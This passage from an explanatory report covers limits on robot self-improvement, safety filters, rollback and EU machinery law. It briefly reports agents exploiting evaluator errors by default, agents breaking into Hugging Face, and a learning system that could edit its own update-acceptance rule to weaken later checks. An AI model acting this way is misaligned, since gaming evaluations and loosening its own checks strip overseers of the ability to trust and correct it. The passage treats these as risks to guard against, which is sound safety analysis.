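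People made 113 repairs to the harness, about twice the number of changes to the robot's skills that passed the tests. People still improved most of the process that judged and guided the agents' improvements to the robot. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra after round 75 did not lead the robot to succeed at the fridge task, though Wang also lowered the reasoning effort and repaired other parts of the system during the run.

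This was one long experiment without a control group, so it cannot show that self-improving robots are impossible. But it gives good reason to expect trouble when a system cannot describe its failures correctly, make the change it needs, or tell whether a change helped. These problems are usually much smaller in programming tests, so success with coding agents is weak evidence of what will happen with robots.

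### Repeated training can undo its own gains

An experiment with language models shows that longer training can undo earlier gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on programming problems with a basic policy-gradient method and a reward for passing tests. In one run, the share of problems solved on the first answer rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200, although the kind of problem and the reward had not changed.

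Lin's explanation is that early updates strengthened useful abilities the model already had, while later ones narrowed it to brittle patterns that had earned reward. The 81% peak comes from a single run, but performance also rose and then fell in repeated runs with two sizes of model. After ten successive stages of training, the larger model solved 11.8% of problems on average. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak and carrying the best version forward raised that figure to 22.2%. Only three runs used this rule, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

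A model can also keep its skills from one round of training to the next while the system that trains it has to relearn the same things about how to train. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing the settings for three successive stages of training. Four of the five had a lower peak score in the last stage than in the first. The exception was a fixed schedule that ignored earlier results. These were single runs, and a follow-up with up to three runs of each method found no reliable differences, so the experiment doesn't show that the fixed schedule is better. It does show that repeating training is a poor substitute for measuring ΔG.

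### Limits that come from the physical world

Robots face these problems and several others that software doesn't. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tried to let robots improve by imitating their own successful attempts. They wanted to study laundry folding but kept having to choose easier tasks, and even folding a single sock was too difficult to score automatically. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and 700 labelled attempts misjudged 10% to 20% of cases.

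The team switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, which was easy to score. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it for the robot to pull. Then a policy with frozen weights got worse over several hundred attempts in one day and recovered after the mitt had gone unused for several hours. The team suspected that handling had gradually changed the mitt's shape. Without a frozen policy for comparison, a change like this could make a good update look harmful.

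Researchers in one study eventually restricted most of their work to rigid objects. Across seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 100 hours of autonomous collection, the robots' own data improved performance by roughly 10%. Collecting a few more human demonstrations usually helped more for the same effort. More recent systems have done better. FIND gained about 17 points, but it relied on tasks that undo one another to avoid most resets.

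A fleet like AgiBot's can collect experience faster than a single robot, but it also needs more maintenance and has more ways to produce bad data. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that unattended collection can fill a dataset with repetitive, mislabelled or dangerous attempts, and recommends monitoring for frozen sensors, failed resets and gradual changes in the scene. Wear can also make skills fail even when no update has changed them. For example, a grasp that worked with one camera calibration may miss after the camera shifts.

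Cameras also miss physical facts that matter to the task. As Han and colleagues explain, an image may show a well-placed grasp without revealing that the object is slipping, or an aligned part without showing that it is not fully inserted. If the robot's predictive model and its reward model rely on the same images, both may miss the same failure. Force and touch sensors can help, but a robot cannot acquire them by practising.

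Redesigning the body would remove some of these limits. Auto-Robotist, for instance, uses lessons from earlier designs to propose new robot bodies, and RoboMoRe searches for a body and a reward together. Most such work is done in simulation. Han and colleagues treat a simulated design, a physical robot built from it, and a robot that redesigns itself as separate kinds of evidence. A new body also requires parts, and assembling and testing it takes far longer than copying a file.

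### General competence on RoboDojo

RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, gives a rough measure of how capable current systems are. On a leaderboard from 28 September 2026 that Han and colleagues reproduce, the best system completed the task in 31.4% of its attempts.

| System | Tasks completed | Progress, standard conditions | Progress, randomised conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalRSI 1.0 | 31.4% | 31.6 | 11.0 |
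| Simate-beta | 28.0% | 40.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 35.3 | 31.4 |

PhysicalRSI 1.0, the system with the self-revising harness, completed the most tasks, but its score fell by about two thirds when conditions were randomised. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer tasks overall, but its score fell much less. The ranking measures skill at the tasks, not how quickly any system improves. Comparisons also need care because different RoboDojo evaluations of GPT-6 Astra gave it different information about the tasks and allowed it different numbers of actions, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out.

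### Whether faster AI research would remove the bottleneck

On one view, physical trial and error will keep robots' self-improvement slow however good AI becomes at research. Suppose one cycle takes eight days of coding and analysis and two days of robot tests. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the cycle shortens from ten days to 2.8. Even if that work took no time, the cycle would still take two days, so progress could speed up by a factor of at most 5. If the robot tests took eight of the ten days, the limit would be 1.25.

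On the other view, AI research will improve the tests as well. Better simulators could replace many physical trials, better reward models could replace human judges, and choosing experiments better could reduce the number of trials needed. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could design still more capable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback could run through a research organisation of AI agents, people and computers, without any one machine rewriting itself. Robots could then benefit from progress made elsewhere.

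GPT-6 Astra is the best example so far of improvement that does not depend on robots practising each task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports an early evaluation in which this general-purpose model outperformed trained robot policies on many benchmarks without task-specific training. But Astra failed more than three quarters of its attempts on the RoboDojo leaderboard, and strong results in simulation do not show how well it would handle slipping, wear and contact on real machines.

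*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) helps locate the disagreement. Its model depends on how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of later research, how quickly further progress becomes harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. As a simple illustration, if each improvement leads to another half as large, the total approaches twice the first improvement, but if each leads to one 10% larger, the improvements keep growing. The same sequence would take about thirty times as long if each improvement took a month to feed back into research instead of a day.

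People who expect slow progress believe robotics involves long delays and quickly gets harder. People who expect fast progress believe AI can reduce both problems. The failure of Wang's experiment supports caution about automated research, but the experiment ran in simulation, so worn motors and scarce robot time did not cause the failure. Many of the obstacles were mistakes in software and testing, which better automated researchers might learn to repair. On present evidence, the case for slow progress is stronger for skills that depend on physical contact and long sequences of actions, and weaker for planning and recognition, where robots can adopt improvements from general-purpose models.

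*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates AI that helps with research from AI that sustains its own improvement with little human direction, and calls the second uncertain. AI could do much of a laboratory's programming while people still choose the experiments, repair the tests and decide which results to believe. That would be evidence of faster research, but showing that the improvement sustains itself would require evidence that each cycle makes the next one more productive.

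### What each view implies for catastrophic risk

If progress in robotics stays slow, AI systems will depend on people for longer to maintain machines, supply parts and recover from failures. That would make it harder for a hostile system to replace human labour, and would give developers more time to notice faults in each generation of robots. Slow progress would protect people much less against AI that does harm by influencing them or through computers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

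If AI research removes the bottleneck, new versions of a robot could arrive faster than people can test them. Wang found that an agent exploits errors in its evaluator by default, and expects more capable agents to do so sooner. Rapid improvement with a faulty safety test could therefore spread dangerous behaviour through a fleet while the fleet's measured performance rose. People could also lose the leverage they have while robots depend on them for repairs and production.

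Software could also improve quickly while robots remain clumsy. The main catastrophic risk would then come from software for a time, and evidence about robots would be a poor guide to it. For robots themselves, the most informative warning would be repeated positive ΔG results on physical machines, with positive gains from the revised procedures, while the number of human repairs per accepted change fell. Wang's experiment needed about two human repairs per accepted change.

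## What holds a learning robot within its limits

Even a robot that improves itself slowly can become dangerous, because a single bad update could make an arm swing too fast near a person. Engineers therefore surround the learned policy with limits that training cannot change. The innermost limits cap what the motors can do, and the outermost determine whether a newly trained policy reaches the robot.

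### Limits on force, speed and workspace

A motor's turning force, or torque, rises with the electric current through it, so the drive electronics can cap the torque by capping the current. Suppose a joint can exert at most 20 newton-metres and the gripper is half a metre from it. Whatever the policy outputs, the joint can push with at most 20 / 0.5 = 40 newtons at the gripper, roughly the weight of a 4 kg object.

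Robots that work near people need a speed limit as well as a torque limit. A torque limit alone does not cap the force of a collision, because a moving arm already carries energy. That energy is ½mv², where m is the arm's effective mass and v is its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed.

A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a defined region, such as the safety box that Asayesh and colleagues used. The controller must start braking before the arm reaches the edge. An arm moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs v² / 2a = 0.1 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. The limit must also allow for what the arm is holding, since a gripper that stays inside the box can still swing a long tray outside it.

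These limits apply regardless of why the policy requested a movement, whether the cause was poor training, reward hacking or a software fault. But they don't account for the task, so a robot limited to forty newtons could still open the wrong drawer or push a glass off a shelf. On a humanoid whose motor layer is a trained network, an update could change any limit the network had only learned to follow, so the limit has to be enforced below that network.

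### Filtering the policy's commands

A fixed speed limit low enough for close contact with people would make a robot needlessly slow when nobody is near. A safety filter, a separate controller that alters or blocks commands that would break a stated physical limit, can adjust to the situation. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the robot is inside the limit and zero at its edge. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m from a person, h = d − 0.5, where d is the current distance in metres. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

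dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up that margin. At 0.7 m from a person, h is 0.2 m. If α is 2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second, so the robot can approach a stationary person no faster than that.

If the policy requests an approach at 1 metre per second, the filter finds the closest command that meets the condition:

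minimise ‖u − uπ‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The policy outputs a proposed command, uπ, and the filter sends the final command, u, to the motor controller. A proposed command to approach the person at 0.3 metres per second would pass through unchanged. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer to the person, and falls further if the person is walking towards the robot.

| Distance | h | Robot's speed limit, person standing still | Robot's speed limit, person approaching at 0.3 m/s |
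|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.4 | 0.8 m/s towards the person | 0.5 m/s towards the person |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.4 m/s towards the person | 0.1 m/s towards the person |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s towards the person | Must retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 | No approach | Must retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster |

If the policy always requests the fastest possible approach to a stationary person, starting from 0.7 m, the robot's margin above 0.5 m shrinks as 0.2 · e^(−2t) metres, with t in seconds. After one second the robot is 0.527 m away, and in theory it never reaches 0.5 m.

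This guarantee holds only if the robot can measure the distance and carry out the filtered command. If its sensors overestimate the distance by 0.1 metres, the robot can come within 0.4 metres of the person. If they miss the person, the filter does nothing. The robot must also be able to brake hard enough. At the permitted 0.4 metres per second, the robot in the example must brake at α × 0.4 = 0.8 metres per second squared. Raising α to 5 would let it approach at 1 metre per second from the same distance, but it would then have to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The motor controller also delays and weakens commands, and a filter that doesn't account for this may let the robot get too close.

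A collision filter can't stop a robot arm from opening the wrong drawer, because that movement may keep a safe distance from everyone. Engineers could add a barrier around the upper drawer, but the software would first have to work out which drawer the instruction rules out, which Robometer failed to do.

A filter can also hide a worsening policy. Suppose the filter changes 1% of the policy's commands before an update and 20% afterwards. The robot might hit nobody in either case, and its task success might barely change, but the new policy would depend far more on the filter. A sensor fault that was unlikely to matter before could now cause an injury. Teams should therefore record how often the filter intervenes and by how much, and investigate the update if either rises.

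Training can make this dependence worse. Suppose the policy outputs a command for a dangerously fast movement, the filter slows the movement down, and the attempt succeeds. If the training code credits the policy's original command, the update makes that dangerous command more likely. Engineers can reduce this effect by recording the command the robot actually carried out, or by subtracting reward when the filter intervenes. But a large penalty could make the robot avoid people so much that it stops doing useful work near them.

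### Falling back to a simpler controller

Sometimes no available command satisfies the filter. If a person walks at 1.5 metres per second towards a robot 0.7 metres away, the robot would have to retreat at 1.1 metres per second, which may be impossible with a wall behind it. The robot needs a fallback for such cases, usually a simple controller that brakes or follows a fixed path to a safe position. Engineers can analyse this controller much more thoroughly than a large neural network, and training the policy does not change it.

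The fallback has to take over while it can still succeed. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.1 m before braking and another 0.25 m while braking. To stop at least 0.5 m from a stationary person, it must switch to the fallback at least 0.85 m away. If the monitor waited until the distance was 0.6 m, the robot would stop only 0.25 m from the person.

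Stopping isn't always the safest response. A humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall, and a robot carrying a heavy load may need to lower it before cutting the power. The fallback must suit the robot and what it is doing. The engineers' proof covers only the conditions they considered, and a wet floor, for example, can make the stopping distance longer than they calculated.

Like the filter, a fallback responds only to the problems that its monitor measures. A distance monitor would not trigger the fallback if the robot smoothly opened the wrong drawer. False alarms are also a problem, because operators may loosen the settings if the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily.

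### Deciding which version runs

Version control acts between updates. Before installing a new policy, a team can test it on tasks the old policy performed well. ROBO-COP did this and rejected some of its candidates. The tests should include situations that are rare at work but important for safety, such as a hand reaching into the robot's path. If the policy passes, the team can first install it on a few robots and compare them with the rest of the fleet. The team also keeps the previous version so that it can reverse the update, or "roll back".

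Ordinary tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a new policy fails dangerously once in every 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Five robots making 100 attempts a day each would take six days. AgiBot's fleet received new weights far too often for any one version to make that many attempts. A company could reduce this problem by continuing training on a central computer while the robots run an older, tested version.

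Another difficulty is that repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a harmful update. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, software that independently tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Han and colleagues propose a concealed audit that tests frozen updates on separate tasks and feeds no results back into them, which makes it harder for the learning system to adapt to the test.

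The rule for accepting updates is part of the process that improves the robot, so a learning system that can edit this rule could weaken the check on every later version, even without changing the reward or the training code. Teams can prevent this by not letting the learning system change the tests or release new versions.

Rollback does not undo all of an update's effects. A robot may still have notes it wrote while running the faulty version, and its training data may include that version's attempts. If the team restores only the weights, the next round of training could bring the fault back. Rollback also can't repair a broken object or undo an injury, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices the problem.

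### What European machinery law requires

Some of these precautions become legal duties from 20 January 2027 under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It covers robots as machinery but excludes, among others, machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, military machines and some household appliances.

One set of requirements applies to autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system must not make such a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

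Other rules apply to machines whether or not they learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and the regulation explicitly applies this ban to the learning phase. Logs must record the versions of safety software uploaded after sale and remain available for five years after each upload. Most machines also need an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other protection.

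A commercial robot could therefore use coding agents like ENPIRE's to improve its training code, but the agents could not loosen a speed limit if that might endanger someone. If the robot is meant to keep learning after it is sold, the manufacturer also has to assess any hazards from those intended changes that are foreseeable when it goes on sale.

It is less clear who defines the task and movement space. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that these choices change frequently. A software update or a new arm may also require a larger space. The regulation leaves such details to future technical standards. Mahler adds that restricting the robot's task and space may not prevent every unexpected harmful action, so the duties to allow correction and keep records matter.

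How the task is defined could affect whether opening the wrong drawer breaks the rules. Opening the upper drawer falls outside the task "open the middle drawer" but within "open drawers in this cabinet". Even with the narrower definition, the regulation's safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. Opening a drawer of towels by mistake would probably be a fault in the product but not a breach of these requirements, while opening a drawer that contains exposed blades could be a breach.

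### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess the safety of many machines themselves. But it requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, for safety components and embedded systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The manufacturer can choose whether the notified body examines the product type, assesses a full quality system or verifies individual units.

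This requirement covers only learned safety functions. A trained network that detects people and slows the arm would trigger it if the network counted as self-evolving, but a policy that chooses how to grasp a cup would not if a conventional controller handled all the safety functions. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Mahler thinks it reasonable to infer that machine learning could produce such behaviour, but this does not settle whether a network still counts once its weights are frozen.

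On the narrow reading, a frozen network does not count because its behaviour no longer evolves. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it, support this reading. The European Union states there that the third-party rules should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving", and a detector with frozen weights can't learn from the images it receives.

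The broad reading relies on the rest of that sentence, which describes the excluded software as also "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". That phrase fits a hand-written rule better than a trained detector, whose behaviour comes from data. The recitals give opacity and dependence on data among the reasons for third-party assessment, and a frozen network still has both. If a detector's training images included few people in wheelchairs, the frozen version could miss them as easily as one that was still learning.

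The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but the broad reading better reflects the rule's purpose. The choice may matter less for protective devices that detect people, because these also appear on a separate list. Manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Without such standards for a trained detector, the manufacturer would need a notified body to assess the device even on the narrow reading.

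Regular updates make the distinction harder to apply. A company might freeze the detector on each robot but replace its weights every week after training on images from the fleet. No version learns while in use, but the safety function keeps changing because of what the robots encounter. It would be hard to defend treating that system as incapable of evolving.

### When an update needs a new assessment

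A change to a robot after sale can require a new safety assessment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls this a substantial modification and sets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

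Whoever substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the affected machine again. People who modify their own robots for non-professional use are exempt. If a company retrained a robot to handle knives, which the manufacturer had not planned for, it might need to add a guard and change the safety controls. The retraining would then probably count as a substantial modification.

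These conditions leave considerable room for planned learning. A manufacturer that had foreseen regular weight updates and assessed their risks would not need a new assessment under this rule just because the robot's behaviour changed. The definition does not make clear whether this still holds when the manufacturer planned the update but not its effect, such as a robot learning to pass closer to people.

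The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, defines AI systems to include those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as Mahler quotes it. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a frozen network can qualify. This avoids the argument about "self-evolving". However, the Act's strict rules for high-risk uses apply to only some AI systems.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act treats a change as substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the original assessment do not require a new assessment. For example, a provider might specify which data a detector may learn from, what it may change, and how well each new version must perform.

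In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from applying directly to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk because of its role in machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules start on the same date for other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately.

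The Commission must carry over the relevant AI Act requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, including a duty to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Omnibus does not require it to carry over the provision on changes fixed in advance, so for robots the main question under the Machinery Regulation will still be whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change.

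The Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months before the additional AI requirements do. The argument about frozen networks may also affect which robots those requirements cover, because the AI Act's high-risk classification depends partly on whether machinery law requires a third-party assessment.
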